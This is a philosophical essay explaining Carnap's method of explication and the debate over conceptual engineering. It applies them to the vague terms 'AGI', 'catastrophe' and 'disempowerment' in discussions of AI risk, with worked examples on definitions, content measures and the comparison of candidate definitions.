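# Defining AGI, catastrophe and disempowerment: Carnap's method of explication applied to the terms of AI risk

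## What is an explication, and what must a good one do?

Explication is a method for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the method in the 1940s and described it most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The practice is much older than the name. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) gives the examples of mineralogists, who followed Friedrich Mohs in explicating hardness by scratch tests, and economists, who have their own exact versions of work and poverty. Philosophers now often treat explication as one kind of conceptual engineering, the broader practice of assessing, repairing, replacing or inventing concepts.

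AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is one of several terms in debates about AI that could use explication. It means roughly AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within days Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. So it is hard to know what either of them was ruling out, or which facts about Astra would have proved him wrong.

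### The two steps

An explication starts from a vague concept, which Carnap called the explicandum, and proposes an exact concept in its place, the explicatum. Carnap described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but then said it would be better to speak of replacing the concept. This correction matters because an explication leaves two concepts, even if people go on using one word for both.

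An explication begins with clarifying the explicandum. Nobody can define it exactly at this stage, or there would be no need for an explication. Carnap thought that, for this very reason, people must do whatever they can to make sure they are talking about the same thing, or the discussion that follows is a waste of time. They can give examples of the uses they mean to include and those they mean to exclude, along with an informal explanation. By Carnap's standard, a listener understands a speaker's term well enough once the listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers often skip this step and start answering questions like "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" without checking that the words in the question are clear enough to start from.

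In one of Carnap's examples, someone who wants an explication of "salt" may first explain that she means the stuff in the kitchen, not the class of compounds that chemists call salts. This only clarifies the explicandum. She gives the explication when she proposes "sodium chloride", or NaCl, as the replacement. Similarly, someone who asks about "true" may set aside "true friend" and "true democracy" and keep the sense in which statements and reports are true. The explicatum could then be the definition of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski gave for formalised languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, adds that clarifying the explicandum should also include identifying the purpose of the explication. A concept that is already clear enough for its purpose needs no explication.

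The other step is to lay down explicit rules for using the explicatum, usually as a definition. The rules have to place it in a system of exact concepts. Brun argues that Carnap did not require this system to be a formal language, though readers have often assumed he did because so many of his examples come from logic. Brun counts some nontechnical work as explication, such as the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of what it is to blame someone.

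In explication, the answer has to be exact although the question cannot be. Both can be exact when someone asks what 3 times 5 is, or what happens when an electric current passes through water. Carnap concluded that we can ask whether a proposed explicatum is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival, but that it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. One explicandum can therefore have several explicata, for different contexts or purposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Peter Strawson and other critics have objected that explication merely changes the subject. But even someone who accepts Carnap's view needs a standard for "more satisfactory", for which he proposed four criteria.

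### The four criteria

Carnap listed them in this order:

1. Similarity. People can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have used the explicandum. The match need not be close, and "considerable differences are permitted".
2. Exactness. The rules for using the explicatum have an exact form, and connect it to a well-built system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. The explicatum is useful for formulating many general statements. These are empirical laws if the concept is an empirical one, and theorems if it is a logical one.
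4. Simplicity. The explicatum is as simple as similarity, exactness and fruitfulness allow.

Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three criteria but did not rank those three against each other. Simplicity matters mainly for choosing between candidates that are otherwise about equally good, and Carnap remarked that scientists benefit greatly from many complicated concepts. All four criteria are matters of degree. On Brun's reading, an explicatum is adequate when it meets each of them well enough for its role, which leaves considerable room for trading one against another.

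Carnap's example of such a trade is the word "fish". In everyday use it once meant roughly "animal that lives in water", so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a much narrower one, that of a cold-blooded vertebrate that breathes through gills, which Carnap called "piscis" to keep the two apart. The two concepts do not even approximately coincide. In Carnap's view, the zoologists changed the rules of the language rather than refuting an old belief that whales are fish, because people who called a whale a fish were using their word correctly. Factual discoveries gave the zoologists a motive for the change, but they could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and stayed much closer to ordinary speech.

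Zoologists replaced the everyday concept "fish" with "piscis" because they expected it to be more fruitful. They can make many more general statements about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills than about animals that live in water, which have rather little else in common. In exchange, they gave up considerable similarity to the old concept, so "piscis" cannot simply be substituted wherever "fish" used to stand. Carnap claimed that zoologists can do without the old concept because they can express most of what they meant by it using the new one, often in a differently built sentence. Brun observes that fishmongers have no reason to make the same change.

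Temperature illustrates what making a concept more exact involves. The explicandum is "warmer", as people judge it by the feeling on their skin. Similarity requires that x have a higher temperature than y in most cases where x feels warmer, though not all. If someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold outside, the room may feel warmer on the second visit even though the thermometer reads the same or slightly lower. People don't treat this as evidence against thermometers. The visitor says, "I thought it was warmer, but I was mistaken", now using "warmer" to mean "having a higher temperature" instead of the feeling.

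Two things can also feel equally warm when a thermometer shows a difference. Carnap considered a definition that would give two objects the same temperature whenever people noticed no difference between them. It would be closer to the explicandum than the temperature of physics, but very impractical, since both the definition and the laws involving temperature would become more complicated. Instead, people used the clear cases of the everyday concept to arrive at a definition, then used the definition to decide the unclear ones. Much the same happens whenever somebody proposes an exact definition for a word with many borderline cases, where competent speakers neither clearly apply the word nor clearly deny it.

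For Carnap, a rigorous formula is not an exact explicatum until someone has said what its symbols stand for. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic are rigorous, and one can derive 3 + 2 = 5 from them. But they hold of any series of objects with the same structure as the natural numbers, so they provide no way to find out whether someone has 5 fingers on their right hand. Gottlob Frege, and later Bertrand Russell, defined the numbers within a system of logic whose terms already had a meaning, and Carnap counted only this as an explication. He stressed the difference because some writers believed they had explicated probability by writing down axioms for it.

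### Classes, comparisons and numbers

Carnap also distinguished three kinds of concept that an explicatum might be. The distinction will matter for AGI, since some definitions of it give a yes or a no and others give a position on a scale. A classificatory concept sorts things into two or a few groups that do not overlap, such as warm and cold, or metals and non-metals. A comparative concept, such as "warmer", expresses that one thing has more of something than another, without using numbers. A quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns a number. Everyday thinking mostly uses classes. Because comparisons and especially numbers allow more exact descriptions and more far-reaching laws, the sciences have tended to move from classes to comparisons to numbers, though not always in that order.

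Carnap thought that researchers, especially in psychology and the social sciences, tend to forget about comparative concepts. When they find no way to measure something, they assume that they can only use yes-or-no classes, though often they could make a comparison. Mohs's scratch test, for example, shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much.

Carnap recommended building comparisons on "at least as warm as" (written ≥) rather than "warmer than", because we can define the other relations from ≥: x and y are equally warm if x ≥ y and y ≥ x, and x is warmer than y if x ≥ y but not y ≥ x. From "warmer than" alone, we can define neither "equally warm" nor "at least as warm as". A more serious difficulty with comparisons is that some pairs may not be comparable at all. We may be able to compare the achievements of two physicists but have no idea how to compare a physicist with a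 historian, in which case we can't rank everyone on a single scale. Anyone who wants to rank AI systems by how general they are will face this problem when one system is better at mathematics and another is better at running a small shop.

Defining a concept quantitatively does not guarantee a good explicatum either. Carnap mentioned psychological concepts that researchers had defined by an exact description of tests, hoping to find laws that connected the scores with other things. Where they found none, they eventually dropped the concept as unfruitful. Carnap did not think such failures should discourage explication, since a comparative concept may still work where a quantitative one has failed.

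### Two concepts of probability

All this was preparation for a book about probability, and "probability" was Carnap's own example of one word with two explicanda. Philosophers and statisticians had long argued about what probability is. Carnap thought the dispute would end once people saw that the word covered two concepts and that science needs both. One is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which is a logical relation between statements. The other is the frequency with which an outcome occurs in a long run of trials, which has to be found by observation.

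Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, draws a closely related distinction between inductive and physical probability, and gives an example in which the two differ. Someone is about to toss a coin, and the only evidence is that it has either two heads or two tails. Given this evidence, the inductive probability of heads is plausibly 1/2. The physical probability is 1 if the coin has two heads and 0 if it has two tails. One person could therefore say that the probability of heads is 1/2, and another that it is certainly not 1/2, without disagreeing, if the first means inductive probability and the second means physical probability.

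"Confirms" turned out to need splitting as well. In the preface to the second edition of his book, in 1962, Carnap separated two senses of it, and admitted that he had failed to keep them apart in places in the first edition. If P(H | E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, and P(H) is its probability beforehand, then

- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E) is greater than some chosen threshold;
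- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

If the threshold for absolute confirmation is 0.9, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 confirms it incrementally but not absolutely. Evidence that lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.95 counts against the hypothesis but leaves it absolutely confirmed. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few plausible-sounding principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this paradox came from confusing the two senses, since some of Hempel's principles are about absolute confirmation and others about incremental confirmation.

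Carnap went on working on an exact concept of inductive probability until he died in 1970, and the later versions give a good idea of what fruitfulness amounts to for a logical concept. One theorem, in Maher's restatement, concerns objects that each have exactly one of at least three properties. Take balls of several colours, and suppose that someone has drawn *s* of them, of which *r* were red. From Carnap's axioms it follows that the probability of red for the next ball is

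(*r* + λγ) / (*s* + λ)

where γ is the probability of red before anyone has drawn a ball, and λ determines how much weight this starting figure keeps as the draws accumulate. If γ is 1/4, λ is 2, and one of the first three balls was red, the probability is 1.5/5, or 3/10. Nobody could get such a result out of the everyday word "likely".

The axioms do not fix the value of λ, and the way Carnap chose it follows his ranking of the criteria quite closely. He applied similarity first, trying different values on a variety of examples and concluding that λ should not be much less than 1 or much greater than 2 if the results were to agree with the concept he was explicating. He used simplicity only to choose within that range, settling for 1 or 2 because whole numbers are the simplest.

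### Three vague words

A word is a good candidate for explication when people agree about enough cases that a definition can be similar to existing usage, but disagree about other cases that matter to them. AGI fits this description. Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the September briefing (quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, because it can only do arithmetic, even though it does that better than anyone. A machine that could do any intellectual work as well as the best people in each field clearly would be. The first large language models are harder to place. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as barely articulate yet general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it was fashionable, does not think even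 the machines of 2026 qualify, because in his view a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. The disagreement arises partly because many people now use "AGI" for a mixture of generality and capability, which are separate properties. Some even use it to ask whether a machine is conscious. So "AGI", like "probability", may need several explicata.

"Catastrophe" is easy to apply in extreme cases. Human extinction caused by an AI system would clearly qualify, as would a pandemic that somebody started with an AI's help and that killed a tenth of the world's population. A chatbot booking the wrong flight clearly would not. It is harder to decide whether the word covers a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for a week and kills forty people, a market crash that destroys a trillion dollars, most of which comes back within the year, or a harm that kills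 as many people as a large war, but over thirty years, so that no single month looks unusual. Deaths, money, speed and the prospect of recovery all seem to count, but ordinary usage has no rule for weighing them. The narrower term "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also has borderline cases, such as a comfortable world in which everyone survives but nothing much can ever improve. As a result, if one forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 and another gives 40%, they may expect exactly the same future but count different outcomes as catastrophes.

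Disempowerment is the loss, by people or by humanity, of the power to shape what happens to them. Humanity would clearly be disempowered if AI systems ran the economy, the courts and the armed forces, nobody could overrule them or switch them off, and what people wanted no longer made any difference. A driver who follows a navigation app but can ignore it whenever she likes is clearly not disempowered. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a government's ministers may reject an AI system's advice but have accepted all of it for ten years, partly because nobody on their staff can still check it. Or suppose people willingly hand over most decisions, live better as a result, and could take the decisions back only by doing themselves ruinous harm. Speakers who agree on every fact about these two societies could still disagree about whether anyone has lost power. It also matters whose power is in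 question. If a small group used AI to seize control of a country, everyone else there would be disempowered even though humans were still in charge, and a definition made for humanity as a whole could miss this case.

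## Does replacing a concept change the subject?

The best-known objection to explication is that it answers a different question from the one people asked. The philosopher Peter Strawson raised it in 1963, in a volume of essays on Carnap. He compared offering a scientific definition to someone who wants to understand an everyday concept to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Readers have often taken this remark for the whole objection, but *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) reconstructs a longer argument behind it.

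### Strawson's argument

Strawson had in mind problems in which people reason with everyday concepts, each step looks right, and they arrive at a conclusion they can't accept. For example, a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken. So the plate is apparently neither warm nor cold, and has no property of that kind at all. Strawson thought that to solve such a problem, a philosopher has to show where the argument goes wrong (or why the conclusion is acceptable after all) and explain why it seemed otherwise.

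Suppose a scientist proposes that everyone talk about temperature instead. The argument no longer works, because the plate has one temperature and anyone who judges it differently is wrong. But the scientist hasn't found the mistake in the original argument. People can be wrong about temperature, but it doesn't follow that they can be wrong about warmth in the same way, and the scientist hasn't explained why it seems odd to say they can.

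Strawson expected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one would regularly change the subject. People use an everyday concept for many purposes at once. They may use "warm" both to describe objects and to express sensations, and puzzles arise where these purposes interfere with each other. A concept designed for science has a narrower use, so nobody can use it to state the puzzle, which remains unsolved.

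One could instead choose an explicatum much closer to the everyday concept. For instance, one could define "warm" as "such that it would feel warm to a typical healthy person at room temperature". Strawson accepted that definitions of this kind can help. But we can learn about the everyday concept from such a definition only if we know exactly where the two concepts agree and differ, which requires an accurate description of the everyday concept. He thought this description provided most of the clarification.

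### Carnap's reply and Maher's defence

Carnap replied that a natural language is like "a crude, primitive pocketknife", useful for a hundred different purposes, but that other tools are better for some purposes. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses her of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports Carnap's method but finds this reply inadequate. The bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, so nobody criticises her. But the person Strawson described is asking about the ordinary concept, which the pocketknife stands for. If someone asks whether evidence makes a hypothesis more probable in the ordinary sense, calculating a newly defined function does not yet answer them.

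Maher offers a better defence. Let S be a sentence in ordinary words, and let S′ be the sentence that results from putting explicata in place of its vague concepts. Finding out whether S′ is true does not settle whether S is true, but it can help in three ways:

- The attempt to write S′ often shows that S was ambiguous or incomplete.
- If the explicata have matched the ordinary concepts well in other cases, that is a reason to expect a match here, and so to expect S and S′ to be both true or both false.
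- People can translate the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound. If it does, they have a direct argument about S.

Maher's example is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes it more probable that all F are G. For instance, finding a black raven would make it more probable that all ravens are black. Anyone who tries to define "makes more probable" exactly soon notices that whether a finding does this depends on what else is known, which Nicod had left out. Maher proved that, with no background evidence, the claim is false for his explicatum. He took this as a good argument that Nicod's claim is false, because the explicatum had matched the ordinary concept well elsewhere and the proof also made sense in ordinary words.

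Pinder finds such arguments plausible but does not think they refute Strawson. Anyone who argues this way uses the old concept alongside the new one, whereas Strawson objected to replacing the old one. The arguments and Strawson's objection can both be right, because people can learn something about a vague concept from an exact one, provided they keep the vague one in mind.

### When the question is a public one

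Some public questions fit Carnap's reply well. After astronomers discovered Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, it was unclear whether they had found a tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Of the nine recognised planets, only Pluto lost its status, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Pinder sees no difficulty here, because the astronomers wanted a principled way to classify objects and weren't trying to resolve a puzzle about the everyday concept. They also had an organisation that could adopt a definition for the profession.

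The question "Has AGI arrived?" is harder to handle this way. An investor who asks it may want to know which companies will make money, an accountant whether she will still have a job in five years, and a minister whether the government still has time to prepare. If a company replies that its model has passed a certain test, it may not have answered any of these questions.

Maher's defence helps to some extent, because trying to make the question exact quickly shows what it left open, such as which tasks count, whose performance is the standard, and how much the system may cost to run. But his argument from past matches is much weaker for AGI than for temperature, where thermometer readings had already matched people's sense of warmth in many ordinary cases. The clear cases for AGI are mostly calculators and the like at one end and imaginary machines at the other, and very different definitions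 classify all of these cases the same way. So a definition that gets the clear cases right may still be a poor guide to the systems people are arguing about.

Another problem is that a definition can be used outside the contexts it was designed for. Maher stresses that Carnap meant an explicatum to replace the old concept only in those contexts. Nobody should try to replace the "probably" in "John will probably be late" with an exact number. But a definition of AGI written for one benchmark or contract can easily end up in a headline, where readers will understand the word in whatever sense they are used to.

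### Similarity against fruitfulness

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck find a conflict within Carnap's method. An explicatum must be similar enough to the explicandum to be about the same thing, but to be fruitful it must also be different enough to reveal something the explicandum could not. They call this the paradox of adequate formalisation. It resembles the older paradox of analysis, in which a correct analysis of a concept means the same as the concept, so nobody learns anything from it. Carnap responded by requiring only similarity rather than identical meaning. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think this makes the problem milder, but that some tension remains because he could not give up similarity altogether.

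One example comes from ancient Greek logic. In the debates of Plato's Academy, people argued from examples and analogies as well as by deduction. Aristotle then defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows by necessity, which excluded arguments from example and analogy. The formal system in his *Prior Analytics* was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises, built from sentences of four forms such as "All A are B". At each step the concept became more exact and stopped covering some arguments that people had been using.

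It may be enough to treat this as a trade-off that depends on the purpose. Pinder reports Jonah Schupbach's proposal that someone who wants a better concept for science should aim for fruitfulness and keep as much similarity as that allows, while someone who wants to clarify a concept should do the reverse. On this view, a researcher looking for regularities in how AI systems improve can move quite far from the ordinary use of "AGI". A legislator who uses "catastrophe" in a law has much less room, because citizens and judges will read the word with its ordinary meaning in mind.

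Dutilh Novaes and Reck also doubt that exactness matters as much as Carnap suggested. They think it is valuable when it makes a concept more fruitful, but see no good reason to want it for its own sake, and think it can even make a clear matter obscure. As an example of fruitful exactness, they discuss simple statistical formulas that compete with experts. In one study, trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They could also see school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Another formula distinguishes neurotic from psychotic patients correctly in 70% of cases, compared with 55 to 67% for experts. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same case, while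 a doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is more likely to see it in the next patient.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge that these formulas are not explications. Researchers could also check the predictions against what happened, but there is no such check on whether a definition of disempowerment is good. The point about consistency still applies, because if forecasters agree in advance on a fixed rule for what counts as a catastrophe, none of them can change it later to make their forecast look better.

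### One concept at a time

One gap Brun identifies in Carnap's method is that its instructions are for replacing a single concept, although concepts usually depend on each other. It is hard to define disempowerment, for example, without also deciding what counts as power, as a decision, and as being able to reverse a decision. Changing any of these definitions may require changing the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* points out that Carnap wanted explications to have a place in larger frameworks where possible. He said less about how to revise a group of concepts together.

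One explicandum may also need more than one explicatum, even within a single field. Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel found a case of this in 1953, when they tried to explicate the amount of information in a statement. They wanted the amounts for two statements A and B to add up only if A and B had no factual consequences in common, but also whenever A and B were independent, like the results of two coin tosses. No measure can do both, because even independent statements share the consequence "A or B".

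So they used two measures, 1 − *p* and log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of a statement before any evidence. Suppose statements A and B are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so the probability of both is 1/4. Measured by 1 − *p*, each statement contains 1/2 and the two together contain 3/4, since the part they share counts only once. Measured by log₂(1/*p*), each contains 1 and the two together contain 2. Both measures are exact, but someone who says only "amount of information" hasn't specified which one they mean.

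### What is the concept for?

Carnap judged a concept's fruitfulness by scientific standards. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who works on gender and race, revised concepts for other purposes too. In 2000 she asked what we want the concepts of gender and race to be, as well as what they are. She calls this method ameliorative analysis. Her purpose was to resist oppression, so she proposed defining "woman" by women's subordinate position in society rather than by biology.

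If a concept can serve a political purpose, people may reject a definition because they reject its purpose. Carnap's scientific examples rarely raised this problem. A company that wants to avoid regulation and a campaigner who wants more of it could each define "AI catastrophe" in a way that serves their aim well. Showing that a definition suits its purpose is therefore not enough to recommend it to everyone. Its author also has to state that purpose, so that others can decide whether they share it.

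Purposes also suggest an answer to Strawson. Perhaps a new concept is about the same subject as the old one if it has the same function, meaning that it does what people wanted the old one to do. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) associates the idea that concepts have functions with Haslanger, and mentions Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp as recent defenders. Brun understands Carnap's similarity criterion in much the same way. This explains why a philosopher may replace the concept of a proposition, roughly what a sentence states, with the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. The replacement can be useful in a theory even if propositions are not really sets.

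Sameness of function is a useful test, but it isn't enough on its own. An everyday concept has many functions, as Strawson emphasised, and an explicatum may keep one of them and lose the others. Two concepts can also serve the same function and still be about different things. For example, a company could promise to have an outside safety review once it has built AGI, or once it has spent a billion dollars on training a single model. Either rule could trigger the review at about the right time, but the cost of training is a different subject from general intelligence.

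There is no agreed account of when replacing a concept changes the subject. Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped much of the recent debate, thinks a word's meaning can change somewhat while its topic stays the same, but he has no theory of what topics are. Sarah Sawyer argues that people are still talking about the same topic, fish, even though the word no longer covers whales. Carnap described the same case as a change in the rules of the language. Whichever of them is right, stating exactly what a new definition changes seems more productive than arguing about whether the subject is still the same.

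### Repairing a concept or making a new one

A simpler reply to Strawson's objection is to admit that the subject has changed and use a new word for the new one. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, complains that much of the literature is about repairing defective concepts. He wants "conceptual engineering" to cover making new concepts too, just as bridge engineering includes building new bridges. He also distinguishes engineering a concept from choosing its label. A philosopher can use the old word for an improved concept or give it a different one. Ned Block, for example, thought that "consciousness" covered several things and used the term "access consciousness" for one of them. A prefix like this shows that the concept is related to the old one but not the same.

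Chalmers often prefers to keep several concepts for different jobs. Even if Haslanger's concept of a woman is better for the purposes of social justice, doctors may still need the biological one for some of their work. He thinks few concepts are so defective that everyone would be better off without them.

Chalmers thinks that whether a concept has an old or a new label makes little difference in principle for theoretical purposes, but matters a great deal in practice because old words have associations, prestige and sometimes legal force. Civil unions could give same-sex couples some of what marriage gave others, but the term "civil union" lacked the power and associations of "marriage". In 1998 Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that a man called Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, has beliefs that are partly in the notebook. They could have called these "e-beliefs", but they kept the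 ordinary word, partly because "belief" is already central to how people explain behaviour.

AI companies have a reason to keep the word "AGI" for whatever they have built. A company that announced it had reached "level 4 on our internal scale" would get much less attention, although readers would be less likely to think they already knew what it meant.

### Who controls what words mean?

Cappelen doubts that conceptual engineers can do much to change meanings. As Koch and colleagues explain, he believes that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as what experts say, how people have used the word since it was introduced, and what the world is like. These influences are too complicated for anyone to understand fully, and nobody controls them. A philosopher who proposes that state-sponsored cyberattacks should count as "war" is therefore very unlikely to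 change what "war" means.

Some replies dispute his theory of meaning. Steffen Koch argues that a group has long-range control over a word's meaning, because the meaning eventually shifts if enough people use the word in a new sense for long enough. Others argue that meaning doesn't matter here. Jennifer Nado imagines that a God of Semantics announces that "marriage" can only ever refer to a union of a man and a woman. She argues that campaigners for same-sex marriage would carry on, because they want people to classify same-sex couples together with other couples. Guido Löhr and Amie Thomasson similarly think that the real aim is to change what people are entitled to call something and what they may conclude from calling it that.

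Changing a word's meaning can also be easy. In one example from Koch and colleagues, a football commentator says she will use "statistician" to mean a fan who never plays but knows all the numbers and the finer points of the rules. She then argues that most referees are statisticians and that former players would do the job better. Her audience understands her immediately, even though the word has a different meaning elsewhere.

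These replies seem mostly right, but they show only that a change of use is possible. Chalmers agrees that changing how people use a word is enough for most practical purposes, but calls it a very difficult social project. His own attempts have failed much more often than they have succeeded, even with technical terms in small academic communities. Definitions of the AI terms will probably work best for a limited audience, as in the commentator's case. Two companies can agree on what "AGI" means in a contract between them, but they can't make journalists, customers or voters use it that way.

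### Concepts that someone has to measure

Grote and Huang (2026) argue in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* that the need for operationalisation, meaning a test or measurement that someone can carry out, also restricts which revisions are viable in machine learning. A new definition can spread more easily there than in everyday language, since a few influential papers or a change to the textbooks may be enough. But researchers are unlikely to adopt a concept they can't test.

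Fairness is an example of what can be lost when we replace a concept, because nobody can fully test the version of fairness that is easiest to defend morally. A model may treat women fairly on average, and black people fairly on average, but still treat black women badly, so it would be better to check combinations of characteristics. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 groups, many of which will be too small for a meaningful statistical test. Researchers can relax the requirements for small groups, but this means a lower standard of fairness for people who are often disadvantaged already. They can also guarantee only a minimum standard of treatment for every group, but this still allows large differences between groups.

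Differential privacy is a more successful case. It limits how much published statistics can change when one person's data are added to or removed from a dataset, and two numbers set how strict the limit is. Grote and Huang think this exactness helped the concept spread to companies and governments by giving them a common vocabulary for negotiating how much privacy to require.

Grote and Huang also warn that revising a concept to serve one function may harm another. European anti-discrimination law deliberately uses general terms so that member states can adapt it to their own legal systems. An engineer who has to check a model for discrimination needs an exact statistical measure, which would be too inflexible for the law. If everyone optimises that measure, they may also forget the richer idea of justice behind it. Grote and Huang therefore recommend revising a concept with a very specific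 context in mind. They still see value in concepts that nobody can measure, since these may show the limits of what measurement can achieve. This matters for disempowerment, because the easiest things to count, such as how many decisions an AI system makes, may not be the ones people are worried about.

### Three tests for the AI terms

Anyone who defines AGI, catastrophe or disempowerment can guard against changing the subject unnoticed by stating three things. Suppose an insurer defines an AI catastrophe as an event in which a fault in an AI system kills at least 100 people within a month.

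1. *What is the function of the definition?* The insurer's is to decide when a policy pays out. That explains why it needs a fixed number and a short period, and why it can accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold. A definition for forecasting or for a law would have to meet different needs.
2. *Which uses of the old word does it give up?* This one excludes financial collapses, deaths spread over many years, and deliberate attacks in which the AI worked exactly as its user intended. The insurer may be happy to exclude them. A forecaster who borrowed the definition to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 would be leaving out much of what people fear.
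3. *Does it keep the old word?* If the insurer announces that there were no AI catastrophes this year, readers will take "catastrophe" in the ordinary sense and may be reassured about things the insurer never counted. "No mass-casualty claims" would be less misleading, and the policy could still pay out under exactly the same conditions.

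## How can one tell what a definition has gained and lost?

An insurer needs a way to find the uses of "catastrophe" that its definition gives up before it can list them. Carnap left criteria for a good explicatum, but no step-by-step method for comparing it with the concept it replaces. The three tests described here are a working synthesis, not an established procedure. They compare which cases on a list the old word and the new definition cover, what a claim using the term rules out under each, and which conclusions people can still draw from that claim under the new definition.

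### Verdicts on cases

The list should include cases where competent speakers clearly apply the word, cases where they clearly don't, and borderline cases. It is best to write the list before choosing a definition, because people who already favour a definition tend to think of cases that suit it.

A definition loses no similarity to ordinary usage by settling a borderline case, and settling such cases is much of the reason for wanting an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it is true, but under an explication of truth like Tarski's, it may turn out not to be a properly formed sentence. A definition does lose similarity when it reverses a clear case, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, and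 the change then has to be justified by the definition's purpose.

The insurer's definition of catastrophe requires a fault in an AI system to kill at least 100 people within a month. It excludes a pandemic that someone deliberately started with an AI's help, which reverses a clear case of catastrophe. It also excludes a cyberattack that kills forty people, but this only settles a borderline case.

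A list of cases can also expose inexactness. Suppose a faulty medical system kills a million people at a steady rate over thirty years. The insurer probably means to exclude such gradual harm, but nearly 2,800 people die each month, so the verdict depends on whether all these deaths belong to one event. The definition leaves this open, even though its threshold is exact.

It matters more which cases a new definition classifies differently, and whether its users will meet them, than what proportion of cases it gets right. Anyone can raise that proportion by adding cases the definition already classifies correctly, such as twenty more chatbots that book the wrong flight.

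### What a claim rules out

A measure of content helps show how much somebody commits to by saying "there will be a catastrophe", which a list of cases doesn't show. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) identified the content of a statement with the possibilities it excludes. Karl Popper similarly argued in the philosophy of science that a theory has more content the more it rules out.

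Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female, and young or old. There are four possibilities for each person, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The statement that one particular person is female excludes 32 of them. A statement that gives the sex and age of two people excludes 60. The weakest informative statements exclude just one result.

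To turn this into a number, they gave each possibility a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. If m(h) is the total weight of the possibilities in which a statement h holds, its content is

cont(h) = 1 − m(h)

This is the simpler of their two measures of information, 1 − *p*, with m(h) in place of *p*. If all the possibilities have equal weight, m(h) is the share of them in which h holds, and the three census statements have contents of 0.5, about 0.94 and about 0.02. Content ranges from 0 for a logical truth, which excludes no possibilities, to 1 for a contradiction, which excludes all of them and is, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel put it, "too informative to be true". A false statement can have high content, so high content is not a merit in itself.

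Suppose there are ten possible histories of the next century, all with equal weight. "Catastrophe" clearly applies in 2 of them, clearly does not apply in 5, and is borderline in 3. The table compares three exact definitions.

| Definition | Clear cases covered (of 2) | Borderline cases covered (of 3) | Clear non-cases covered (of 5) | Content of "there will be a catastrophe" | Content of "there will be no catastrophe" | Clear verdicts reversed |
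|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| A, widened | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Definition A covers three histories, so someone who predicts a catastrophe in this sense rules out the other seven. Definition B covers four and rules out six, but it misses one clear catastrophe and includes three histories that clearly don't contain one. Both definitions are perfectly exact, since each classifies every history, but only A is similar to the ordinary word.

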